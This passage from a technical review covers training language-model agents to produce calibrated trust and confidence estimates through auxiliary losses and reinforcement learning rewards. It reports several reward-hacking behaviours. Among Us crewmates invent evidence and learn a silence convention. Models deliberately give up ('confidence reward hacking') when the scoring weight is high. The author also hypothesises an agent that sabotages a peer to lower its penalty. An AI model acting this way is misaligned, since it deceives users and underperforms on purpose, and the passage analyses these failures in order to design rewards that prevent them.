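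1. **The encoder updates the agent's beliefs.** A small recurrent network reads a structured summary of what the agent knows, including messages from its partner. It produces a context, which goes to the language model and the critic, and two predictions. The task-belief prediction concerns hidden facts about the task, such as whether the partner has the phone number it needs. The partner prediction concerns which of four types of action the partner will take.
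2. **A labelling rule fills in the answers.** After the episode, the rule reads the full record and the environment's hidden state, and writes down the correct answer for each prediction at each turn. The agents never see these labels while acting.
3. **The losses compare predictions with labels.** The task beliefs use binary cross-entropy, with a mask that leaves out entries without a usable label. The partner prediction uses cross-entropy over the four action types.
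4. **The update sends each loss to its own part of the system.** The critic learns from the error in its reward predictions and the language models learn from the policy loss. The encoder learns from both of these losses and from the prediction losses.

The task reward therefore trains the encoder and can change the features that the predictions use. It doesn't train the two prediction heads, because the language models and the critic receive only the context as input. The prediction losses affect the language models only through that context, so they don't directly train the answer a model would give if a user asked how likely its partner was to succeed.

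Chen and colleagues compared BCMAAC with MAAC, an otherwise similar method without the encoder, and with versions that used only one kind of prediction. The scores are success rates, except in the two web-based gathering tasks, where they measure how well the answer matched the correct one.

| Task | MAAC | Partner prediction | Task beliefs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Gathering | 78.4% | 83.7% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
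| Bridge Building | 80.6% | 89.3% | 84.8% | 94.4% |
| Cross-Lingual Gathering | 45.1% | 50.9% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Multi-Source Gathering | 47.6% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 58.5% |
| Stateful Tool | 59.2% | 64.5% | 70.4% | 77.5% |
| Filesystem Wrangling | 58.9% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 73.0% |

Using both predictions gave the best result on every task, but the gains over MAAC may not come entirely from the prediction losses, because MAAC also lacks the encoder and its structured summary. The comparison doesn't include a version with the encoder but no prediction losses. The last two columns are a fairer test of partner prediction, since both versions have the encoder and the task beliefs. There, partner prediction added 1.6 to 9.6 percentage points.

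The test sets were also small, with between 3 and 30 examples per task. Stateful Tool had 15, so the 7.1 points partner prediction added there amount to about one more success. Chen and colleagues averaged five training runs, which reduces the noise from training but doesn't show how the method would do on other examples. The differences went in the same direction across six tasks, which is better evidence than any single difference.

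Predicting that a partner will send a message is different from predicting that the message will be right, but a designer could adapt the method by replacing the action type with a label for whether the partner's next piece of work succeeds. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) already has a suitable kind of output. It gives a probability for each item on a list of possible intentions, such as picking up an onion in a cooking game, and learns by binary cross-entropy from labels that the environment supplies.

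The designer would also have to decide whether the policy reads the estimate. In BCMAAC, the policy reads only the context, so it can ignore what the heads predict. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) instead makes a model predict other agents' goals from its explicit estimates of their beliefs and desires. In seven of eight comparisons with held-out beliefs, this was more accurate than adding the same losses as auxiliary losses. This design also lets researchers change an estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. With a trust estimate, the same test would show whether the agent relies on A less when its estimate for A is lower. The designer would need to put a stop-gradient between the estimate and the policy. Otherwise, the task reward could push the estimate away from A's true reliability whenever a wrong estimate produced better actions.

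### Predicting who the impostor is

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and Sadigh, 2025) studies a problem closer to trust, using a version of the game Among Us in which four crewmates complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates were language models with 1.5 billion parameters.

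Before the discussion and after each message, the environment prompted every living crewmate to say whom it would vote for. The listening loss was the negative log of the probability the model gave to the true impostor. Trained with this loss alone, the model identified the impostor 62% of the time, up from 20% for the original model.

Reinforcement learning on the game's reward did not teach models to identify impostors. When Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a model that already had this skill, the model soon voted for everyone with equal probability. A crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote wrongly and win because the others were right, so the reward is a weak signal of whether each vote was correct. Adding the listening loss raised the win rate substantially. Models trained with the full method, which also rewarded useful messages, won twice as often as those trained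 with reinforcement learning alone.

The reward for messages depended on influence, since a crewmate earned it when its message increased the probability that the other living crewmates gave to the true impostor. With this reward, the crewmates began to accuse suspects and cite evidence, but they sometimes invented the evidence. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that small models may simply recall events badly, but also observe that the crewmates chose whatever was most convincing.

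When all the crewmates trained together, they also sometimes learned to stay silent, so that only the impostor spoke and everyone voted for the speaker. They won nearly every game this way, but the strategy would have failed against an impostor who knew the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's parameters fixed. The listening loss probably did not cause the silence, since winning was also rewarded, but the silence would still have lowered that loss without making the crewmates any better at judging evidence.

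### Whether the predictions are calibrated

None of the five training experiments reports calibration for its predictions about other agents.

| Experiment | What the output predicts | Main evidence reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez-Leal and colleagues | Next action | Game rewards |
| Moreno and colleagues | Hidden collections and beliefs | Game rewards and their correlation with belief loss |
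| Huang and colleagues | Movements and future rewards | Game results and their correlation with prediction accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Task facts and partner's type of action | Task results |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Identity of the impostor | Accuracy and win rates |

Better task results don't show that the predictions are calibrated, because a policy can make good use of badly calibrated information. Agent Z in the first section was badly calibrated, but a policy that learned to check every answer Z rated below 0.8 would make perfect decisions. In Huang and colleagues' system and in BCMAAC, the policy doesn't read the predictions, so the shared features can be useful even when the predictions are poor. A lower belief loss, as in Moreno and colleagues' experiments, is better evidence, but it can come from better discrimination without better calibration.

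There is reason to expect overconfidence in Sarkar and colleagues' game because the model voted with the same probabilities that the listening loss trained. If the evidence gives one suspect a 0.7 chance of being the impostor, the listening loss is lowest at 0.7, but a crewmate usually does best by voting for that suspect every time, which means a probability of 1. Training one output on both objectives should push it above 0.7. A separate head for the belief would remove this conflict, and a designer could check that head's calibration with the labels that the training program already stores.

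## Using the score as a reinforcement learning reward

A language-model agent can also reason about the evidence and then write its trust estimate as text. It might read peer A's record, notice that A does better at algebra than geometry, look up how A handled a similar question, and then write "0.75". A prediction loss can't train all of this directly, because the agent samples its reasoning one word at a time and no gradient flows from the final number back through those discrete choices. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that gradient, because it makes the whole response more or less likely depending on how well the estimate scored.

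*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score directly to the probabilities that a model gives to each confidence value it could write. This loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value closest to its true chance of being right. It can train the model's choice of confidence value, but not its earlier choices about what to look up or how to reason.

If the agent can give a good estimate without those earlier steps, a direct loss is usually better. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the labels are known, applying a proper scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum as a policy gradient, without the sampling noise.

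A reward can also train a model to search for evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a reward to train a language model that searches news articles and forecasts events. They then gave the articles found by the trained and untrained models to the same four language models. All four forecast better from the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's forecasts were better by about 0.06. The reward therefore improved both searching and forecasting, but most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities.

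### One training step

Suppose A's reliability is 0.75 and A has already answered a new question, but the agent can't see the answer. One step of training goes as follows.

1. The agent reads A's record and the new question, and writes several responses. Each contains some reasoning and ends with an estimate. In this example there are four responses, with estimates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.
2. The training program checks A's answer against the key, which gives the label y.
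3. Each response receives the negative Brier score, −(q − y)². In *FutureWorld* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with this reward, a response without a valid probability receives −1, the lowest possible score.
4. The program subtracts the group's mean reward to get each response's advantage, and updates the model accordingly. It applies this update only to words the agent wrote, so A's record is left out, just as *FutureWorld* leaves out search results.

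| Stated estimate | Advantage if A is right | Advantage if A is wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.010 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.010 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.010 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.010 |

The agent can't learn calibration from a single step. If A is right, the update favours 0.9 most, and if A is wrong, it favours 0.6. Over many questions, the average advantage is highest for 0.7 and 0.8, the two estimates closest to 0.75. These average advantages are much smaller than the advantages in any one step, so the agent needs many questions to learn from them.

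### Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers

The best-known experiment with this kind of reward scores a model's confidence in itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer a question, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence q. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards right answers and the second is the negative Brier score.

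The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone. They also trained classifiers, each a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model, to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, given its reasoning and answer.

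The table includes AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the first section's comparison of agents X and Y. It is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The last two columns are averages over six sets of unfamiliar questions.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
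| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness only, with Brier-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, which is what a model would get by claiming near-certainty every time. RLCR almost eliminated this calibration error on HotpotQA, with little change in accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it was much better calibrated than the correctness-only model, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was large, at 0.21.

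RLCR's stated confidence only modestly separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.62.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the analysis and 0.03 when it included it.

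The classifiers are relevant to trust between agents because they judge another model's answers. They did slightly worse than RLCR on HotpotQA. On mathematics, after training on 15,000 problems, both classifiers matched RLCR's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. After the same training, RLCR was somewhat better calibrated than either classifier on unfamiliar questions. So a direct loss is a serious alternative to a reward when the agent can read a peer's full reasoning.

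A large fall in ECE can also come from learning little more than the average success rate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used several Brier-type rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But the agent's success rate was 0.057, so always stating 0.057 would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The agent did learn somewhat more than the average, since AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 early in each task, when prediction is most useful.

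### How GRPO can undo a proper score

The training step above leaves out standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division makes the agent overconfident even when the scoring rule is strictly proper.

In the example, the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.057 if A is right and 0.168 if A is wrong. Dividing by it therefore multiplies the advantages by about 18 when A is right but by about 6 when A is wrong.

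| Stated estimate | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.010 | −0.80 |
| 0.7 | +0.010 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | +0.010 | +0.37 |
| 0.9 | −0.010 | +0.51 |

The update now favours 0.9, although A's reliability is still 0.75. Ye and colleagues give a formula for the estimate that the divided score favours when the group is large. With two outcomes, and ignoring a small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation, it is

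(r/σ₁) / (r/σ₁ + (1 − r)/σ₀)

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards when A is right and when A is wrong. In the example this is 0.90.

The estimate doesn't stop at 0.90, because the standard deviations change as the agent learns. Suppose the agent's estimates cluster tightly around 0.75. Without the division, a failure by A pushes the estimate down three times as hard as a success pushes it up. Successes are three times as common, so the pushes balance. The division makes both pushes the same size, so the more frequent successes move the estimate towards 1. If A's reliability were below one half, the same process would move the estimate towards 0.

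Changing to another strictly proper rule doesn't help. Under every smooth proper rule, by the formula given earlier, the push after a failure is q/(1 − q) times the push after a success, and the division cancels this ratio. When estimates are tightly clustered, the division in effect turns any such rule into absolute error, which rewards false certainty.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this problem and tested it in two experiments, both with a log score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed probability of "yes". The model was a table that gave, for each category, the probability of stating each value from 0.01 to 0.99. If each category were a peer and "yes" meant that the peer was right, this would be a minimal version of learning whom to trust.

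In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The results came from laboratory data, and the test used genes that were not in the training set.

| Training method | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
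| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned prediction of the reward. Neither divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

On the artificial questions, standard GRPO ended up stating 0.99 for every category with a probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Yet when Bereket and Leskovec counted a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 0.5, all four methods were about equally accurate in both experiments. A designer who monitored only this accuracy would miss the overconfidence.

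Bereket and Leskovec did not train with the Brier score, but they calculated that the division would distort it in a similar way. Ye and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They did two training runs with a Brier reward and two with a log reward, keeping the division in one run of each pair and removing it in the other. They then tested the models on 230 later events, with forecasts on several dates for each. Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better.

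| Reward and measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Brier reward, log score | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log reward, Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log reward, log score | −2.127 | −1.542 |

Removing the division improved both scores under both rewards. The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731 in the main evaluation, so training with the division seems to have been worse than not training.

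The first row overstates how much the division distorted the probabilities, because it includes invalid forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Of the 3,188 forecasts in each run, 121 were invalid with the division and only 3 without it. These account for roughly half of the 0.09 difference in that row, but for almost none of the difference under the log reward. Ye and colleagues also compared only the questions on which both models gave valid forecasts, and still found significant improvements in both scores. The division mostly harmed calibration rather than discrimination, and the accuracy of the most likely outcome did not differ significantly.

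Subtracting the group's mean without doing the division fixes this. Ye and colleagues prove that the average update then points in the same direction as it would with the proper score alone. They also show that with more than two outcomes, the division can make forecasts too cautious or move probability between outcomes, so it can distort forecasts without making them overconfident. This could affect an agent that splits its probability among several peers.

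Damani and colleagues removed the division from RLCR, so someone who adds the same reward to standard GRPO, which keeps the division, might not reproduce their good results.

### What changes when the estimate is about a peer

The proof that an honest estimate earns the best expected score applies whether the estimate is about the model's own answer or a peer's. RLCR also needs a condition to stop a model from failing on purpose, but that condition is unnecessary when the estimate is about a peer that has already answered.

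One of Damani and colleagues' tests also applies to trust in peers. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1, but on unfamiliar questions they were often higher. If peers A and B give contradictory answers, an agent that trusts both at 0.8 must be trusting at least one of them too much. A designer can check for this without knowing the right answer.

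GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably more harmful for training trust in peers than for training self-confidence. When a model judges its own answers, each response in a group can give a different answer, with its own outcome. In a large group, the standard deviation is then nearly the same whether a given response is right or wrong, so the division should distort the score less. A peer usually answers once, so every response in the group is scored against the same outcome, as in the cases that Bereket and Leskovec analysed. The designer could have the peer answer again for each response, but removing the division takes much less computation.

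An agent also has less evidence about a peer than about itself. In RLCR, the model states its confidence after writing out its own solution, and its internal activity may contain signs of doubt that never appear in the text. Damani and colleagues suggest that producing the solution and the confidence with the same model may be one reason RLCR did better than the classifiers on unfamiliar questions. An agent judging a peer cannot access the peer's internal activity and may see only a final answer. Even if it can read the peer's reasoning, that reasoning may leave out whatever caused a mistake.

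Peers can also change more abruptly than the agent itself, because a developer can replace one overnight. During RLCR, the model's ability changes gradually and each new answer gives it a fresh label, so its confidence can adjust. If the agent trained with the same few peers throughout, it may have memorized a reliability estimate for each name instead of learning to judge reliability from a peer's track record.

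To prevent this, the designer can give peers new names in each episode and make their reliabilities vary widely. If reliabilities are spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.8, an agent that always states 0.75 has an expected Brier loss only 0.0008 higher than one that knows each reliability exactly, so an agent has almost no reason to read the record. If reliabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, always stating 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. Applying the Beta formula to ten marked results reduces that loss to 0.181, close to the 0.167 expected with exact knowledge.

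An agent that works with the same peers for weeks might also keep notes about them. Ye and colleagues tested something similar by letting the model carry a notebook from one forecast date to the next. Forecasts with the notebook were no better than those without it, with Brier scores of 0.630 and 0.626. The researchers suggest this was because the reward for each forecast applied only to text from the same date, so a useful note received no reward for improving a later forecast. To train an agent to keep good notes about its peers, a designer would probably need to give those notes some credit for later scores.

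### The missing experiment

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have used a proper score as a reinforcement learning reward for numeric trust in a peer and then reported whether that trust was calibrated, though several come close.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to read two solutions to a problem and rate each from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be right. The reward was a log score. The training solutions came from another copy of Qwen3-8B, but the trained model could also judge solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. When the trained model decided whether more attempts were needed on a set of competition problems, the system reached 77% accuracy and used three quarters as much text as majority voting.

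This model rates the solutions it is shown and has no record of who wrote them, so it can't learn that one peer is more reliable than another. Garg and colleagues found that its ratings varied less and were further apart for right and wrong solutions. They call the ratings calibrated, but these findings are evidence of consistency and discrimination, not calibration.

Users also need to convert the ratings before treating them as probabilities. To keep the log score finite, Garg and colleagues convert a rating v to 0.1 + 0.08v before scoring it. The best rating for a solution with a 0.75 chance of being right is therefore 8.1, and the best rating for any chance of 0.9 or more is 10. A user who read a 10 as certainty would be overconfident even if the training had worked perfectly.

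In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models debate a question and see one another's answers and confidence. Each model receives a reward for answering correctly and a log score for its confidence in its own answer. A model has to judge its peers to score well, but it never states how much it trusts any of them, so the score doesn't measure how accurate that judgement is.

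Two other systems represent trust as a number, but neither rewards the agent for an accurate estimate. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) estimates each debater's reliability from how often it was right in similar past debates, and marks that debater's answer as high-confidence if the estimate is above a threshold. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, one version of the negotiating agent rates each counterpart between 0 and 1 after an episode, using criteria it chooses itself, and a fixed formula combines the rating with the old trust score. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained became steadily better at naming the most reliable peer, but never stated a probability.

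The best evidence of calibration when one model judges another may therefore come from Damani and colleagues' classifiers. They were trained with a proper score to give numeric estimates of another model's success, and their ECE was as low as 0.07 on familiar questions. But the score was used as a direct loss rather than a reward, and the classifiers always judged the same model and received its full reasoning as input.

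## Weighting the score against the task reward

An agent that does a job as well as judging its peers earns both a task reward and a scoring reward, and the designer has to decide how much the score should count. With the Brier score, the total is usually

R = task reward − k(q − y)²

where k is the weight on the score. RLCR used k = 1, and so does *RL-ARC* (2026), a more recent method for training a model's confidence in its own answers.

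A strictly proper score rewards honest estimates whether or not the task succeeds. The expected Brier loss of an honest estimate p is p(1 − p), which is zero when failure is certain. Because the agent's actions can change the chance of success, a score with enough weight can give the agent a higher expected reward for an action that is sure to fail than for one with an uncertain outcome, even though its estimates are honest in both cases.

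### When failing on purpose pays

Suppose a model answers questions and states its confidence in each answer, and it would get a certain question right 30% of the time if it tried. With k = 2, trying and honestly stating 0.3 earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. Writing "Unknown" and stating 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving up. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

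The model can also gain by giving up only some of the time. If it writes nonsense on two thirds of its attempts, it will be right 10% of the time, and honestly stating 0.1 will earn it −0.08, which is better than −0.12.

An honest model with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p − kp(1 − p). If k is above 1, giving up completely earns more reward than trying whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This threshold is one third for k = 1.5, one half for k = 2 and three quarters for k = 4.

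Tan and colleagues set three conditions to rule out this kind of hacking. The total reward is f(q) for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) for a wrong one.

1. **Interpretability:** f rises with q and g falls, so confidence adds to the reward for a right answer and to the penalty for a wrong one.
2. **Proper scoring:** the reward is strictly proper.
3. **Best effort:** the expected reward of an honest model rises with its probability of being right.

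They also prove that proper scoring implies interpretability, so best effort is the condition that a strictly proper rule can fail to meet.

Their main theorem makes the conditions easy to check. A smooth reward satisfies a weak version of all three, which allows ties, exactly when

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q = h(q), with h(q) ≤ 0 for every q

and f is at least as large as g at the lowest possible confidence. If h is always negative, the reward satisfies the strict version. This h is the curvature of the convex function G from the section on scoring rules, with its sign reversed, so the requirement on h only restates that the rule is proper.

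A right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence to ensure best effort. An honest model's expected reward is p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), and under a proper rule its slope is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls as p increases, a slope that is at least zero at the lowest confidence is also at least zero at every higher confidence, so the expected reward never falls as p increases.

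A designer therefore only needs to check that, at confidence 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. With a Brier weight of k, the right answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k must be at most 1. Damani and colleagues had already proved this for the Brier score, and Tan and colleagues extended the analysis to rewards in which the bonus for a right answer varies with confidence.

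The log score fails this test at every weight, because a right answer with confidence 0 receives an infinite penalty. It can still be safe if the designer requires confidence to be at least 1/(1 + e^(1/k)). That minimum is 0.27 for a weight of 1, which would rule out many honest estimates, but only 0.005 for a weight of 0.19.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training small language models to answer questions and state confidence in their own answers. One dataset, HotpotQA-Modified, leaves out relevant paragraphs, much as Damani and colleagues did. Easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither, so the model must answer the hard ones from memory. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 (3B), with calibration figures for the hard questions only.

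| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE, hard | Brier score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.737 | 0.730 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 0.190 | 0.198 |
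| Correctness and log, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Log only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The results match the theory closely. A Brier weight of 1 had almost no effect on accuracy, while a weight of 2 more than halved it on hard questions, to below the 12% that the model scored before reinforcement learning. Weighting the log score equally with the task reward did more damage, because giving up then yields a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 0.65.

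The models with the best ECE and Brier scores here answer almost nothing correctly, so these scores are a misleading basis for choosing a model. Accuracy minus the Brier score is a better guide. Over all three difficulty levels, it was 0.213 for a Brier weight of 1, 0.168 for a weight of 2, and 0.054 for the equally weighted log score.

Tan and colleagues also show some responses from the last step of training with a Brier weight of 2. For one question, the model gave essentially the same company name in all eight responses, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. For another, it gave eight responses like "Unknown" or "Not provided", with a confidence of 0. For a third, it gave up six times and guessed twice, with confidences of 60 and 70. These examples are hand-picked, but they fit the prediction that the model should attempt an answer only when its chance of being right is above one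 half.

Damani and colleagues saw the same thing on an artificial task where even a well-trained model was right only about a third of the time. With a log score, the model gave an invalid answer with confidence 0 on nearly every question, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was almost perfect. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.02.

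The theory predicts when a model can earn more reward by giving up, but models don't always learn to do so in training. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult math problems, Qwen 2.5 (3B) gave up almost entirely with either a Brier weight of 2 or a log weight of 1. On BigMath, an easier set, a Brier weight of 2 barely changed its accuracy, even on the hardest third of the questions, where it was right only about a third of the time. Gemma 4 (E2B) gave up on 67% of hard HotpotQA-Modified questions with a Brier weight of 2 but on only 9% with a log weight of 1, although the log reward gives a stronger incentive to give up.

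A designer may want a model to give up when its chance of being right is low. Tan and colleagues show how to build a reward that encourages this below a chosen threshold. But an honest guess with a confidence of 0.3 is usually more useful than "Unknown", because the user can ignore the guess.

### Why a safe weight can still reduce accuracy

A reward that meets all three conditions has the right optimum, but training may not reach it. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It passes the test, since both values are 0 at confidence 0, yet the model trained with it on DeepMath-103K was right only 26.4% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. They suggest that heavy penalties for overconfidence make the model favour low-confidence responses early in training. These are less often right,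 so the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar problem with RLCR on Qwen3-8B. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, RLCR's accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained on correctness alone and also asked for its confidence. This is their most striking comparison, but across all five mathematics sets, RLCR averaged 56.5% and the other model 57.4%.

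The trouble arises partly because the score applies to the whole response, including the reasoning. Suppose all four responses to a question are wrong, three with a confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.1. With k = 1, their rewards are −0.81, −0.81, −0.81 and −0.01, so the last has an advantage of +0.60. The update then reinforces its reasoning as well as its low confidence, although the reasoning was as wrong as the others'.

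### Choosing which peer to use

The best-effort condition also applies to an agent that chooses which peer should do a task. Tan and colleagues' analysis did not cover peers, so the calculations from here on extend it. No training experiment appears to have tested these calculations.

Suppose the agent hands a task to a peer with reliability r and honestly states r. It earns 1 if the peer succeeds, and the designer scores only the peer it used. Its expected reward is

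r − k·r(1 − r)

The slope of this expression is 1 − k + 2kr, so the reward rises with reliability throughout the range only if k is at most 1.

| Peer's reliability | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.000 | −0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.090 | −0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.490 | 0.280 |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.810 | 0.720 |

With k = 2, the agent earns more reward by using a peer that almost always fails than one that succeeds 30% of the time. More generally, it earns more with the worse of two peers when their reliabilities add up to less than 1 − 1/k. That limit is 0.5 when k = 2, so the agent makes this mistake only when both peers succeed less than half the time.

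The mistake would be harder to notice than a model writing "Unknown". The chosen peer performs as well as it can, and the agent's trust estimates are accurate. The agent is wrong only in how it relies on peers, which a calibration test would not reveal.

The limit of 1 applies when a peer's success adds a full point to the task reward, but it often adds less. Suppose the agent checks the peer's work and repairs 80% of its failures. The peer's success then adds only 0.2 to the expected task reward, so k must be at most 0.2. With k = 1, the agent would earn more from the peer with reliability 0.02 (0.784) than from the peer with reliability 0.3 (0.65). A designer who improves the agent's ability to recover from errors may therefore need to lower the weight on the score.

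### Peers whose work the agent does not use

If the agent ignores a peer's work, that peer's success adds nothing to the task reward, so no positive weight k is safe. Suppose the agent uses peer A's answer, but the designer also scores its estimate for peer B, whose reliability is 0.7. An honest estimate for B has an expected penalty of 0.21k. If the agent can make B fail for certain, perhaps by sending it useless instructions, it can state 0 and avoid the penalty without losing any task reward.

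The agent would gain just as much by making B certain to succeed, but that is usually harder. Small acts of sabotage would not help the agent, because the expected penalty first rises as B's reliability falls towards one half. The agent gains only if it lowers B's reliability below 0.3.

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this problem in prediction markets, where people earn money by forecasting events. For example, a company's internal market on whether a product will be released successfully may reward an employee for sabotaging the product. They characterised all the proper scoring rules that do not create such incentives, and called these rules principal-aligned.

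The closest experimental evidence comes from agents rewarded for making another agent's behaviour stable. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a weighted average of a task reward and a stability reward. In most of their tests, the stability reward was −1 if the other agent's inferred strategy had changed since the last interaction and 0 otherwise.

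In one game, a speaker told the agent which landmark to go to, using a code the agent had to learn. The speaker kept the same code if the agent came near it and otherwise picked a new one at random. The agent learned to detour past the speaker before going to the landmark and earned more task reward than any agent it was compared with. An agent trained on stability alone also learned to keep the code fixed but did not pursue the landmark at all.

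An agent trained with reinforcement learning can learn to make another agent predictable when the reward favours it. In Wang and colleagues' games, stability usually helped with the task, and the other agents followed simple rules that made them easy to influence. The researchers did not reward forecasts or test whether an agent would make a peer fail, so sabotage to improve a forecasting score remains a prediction.

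### Removing the incentives

A designer can avoid the problem with unused peers by scoring only the peer that the agent uses and keeping k no larger than the value of that peer's success. But the agent then gets no training signal about the peers it avoids, so its estimates for them may stay wrong.

The alternative is to fix the list of scored peers before the agent acts. In the earlier example, the peers have reliabilities of 0.02 and 0.3, and k = 2. If the designer scores both estimates whichever peer the agent uses, the expected scoring reward is −0.459 either way. The choice then affects only the task reward, so the agent should use the better peer, whatever the weight. If getting labels for every peer on every task takes too much computation, the designer can draw one peer at random before the agent chooses and score only the estimate for that peer.

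A fixed list does not remove the incentive for sabotage if the agent can still influence the peers on it. One way to remove the incentive is to have the peers finish their work before the agent acts. Another is to add a bonus for each scored peer that succeeds, so that the agent receives k[y − (q − y)²] per peer. An honest estimate then earns kr² on average, and the agent would lose 0.49k by making B fail, instead of gaining 0.21k. However, the bonus also rewards the agent for helping peers whose work it doesn't need, which could distract it from the task.

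Another approach applies the score only to the words that state the estimate. Ma and colleagues do this for a model's confidence in its own answers. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The training program applies an advantage computed from correctness only to the text before the marker, and one computed from the confidence reward only to the text after it.

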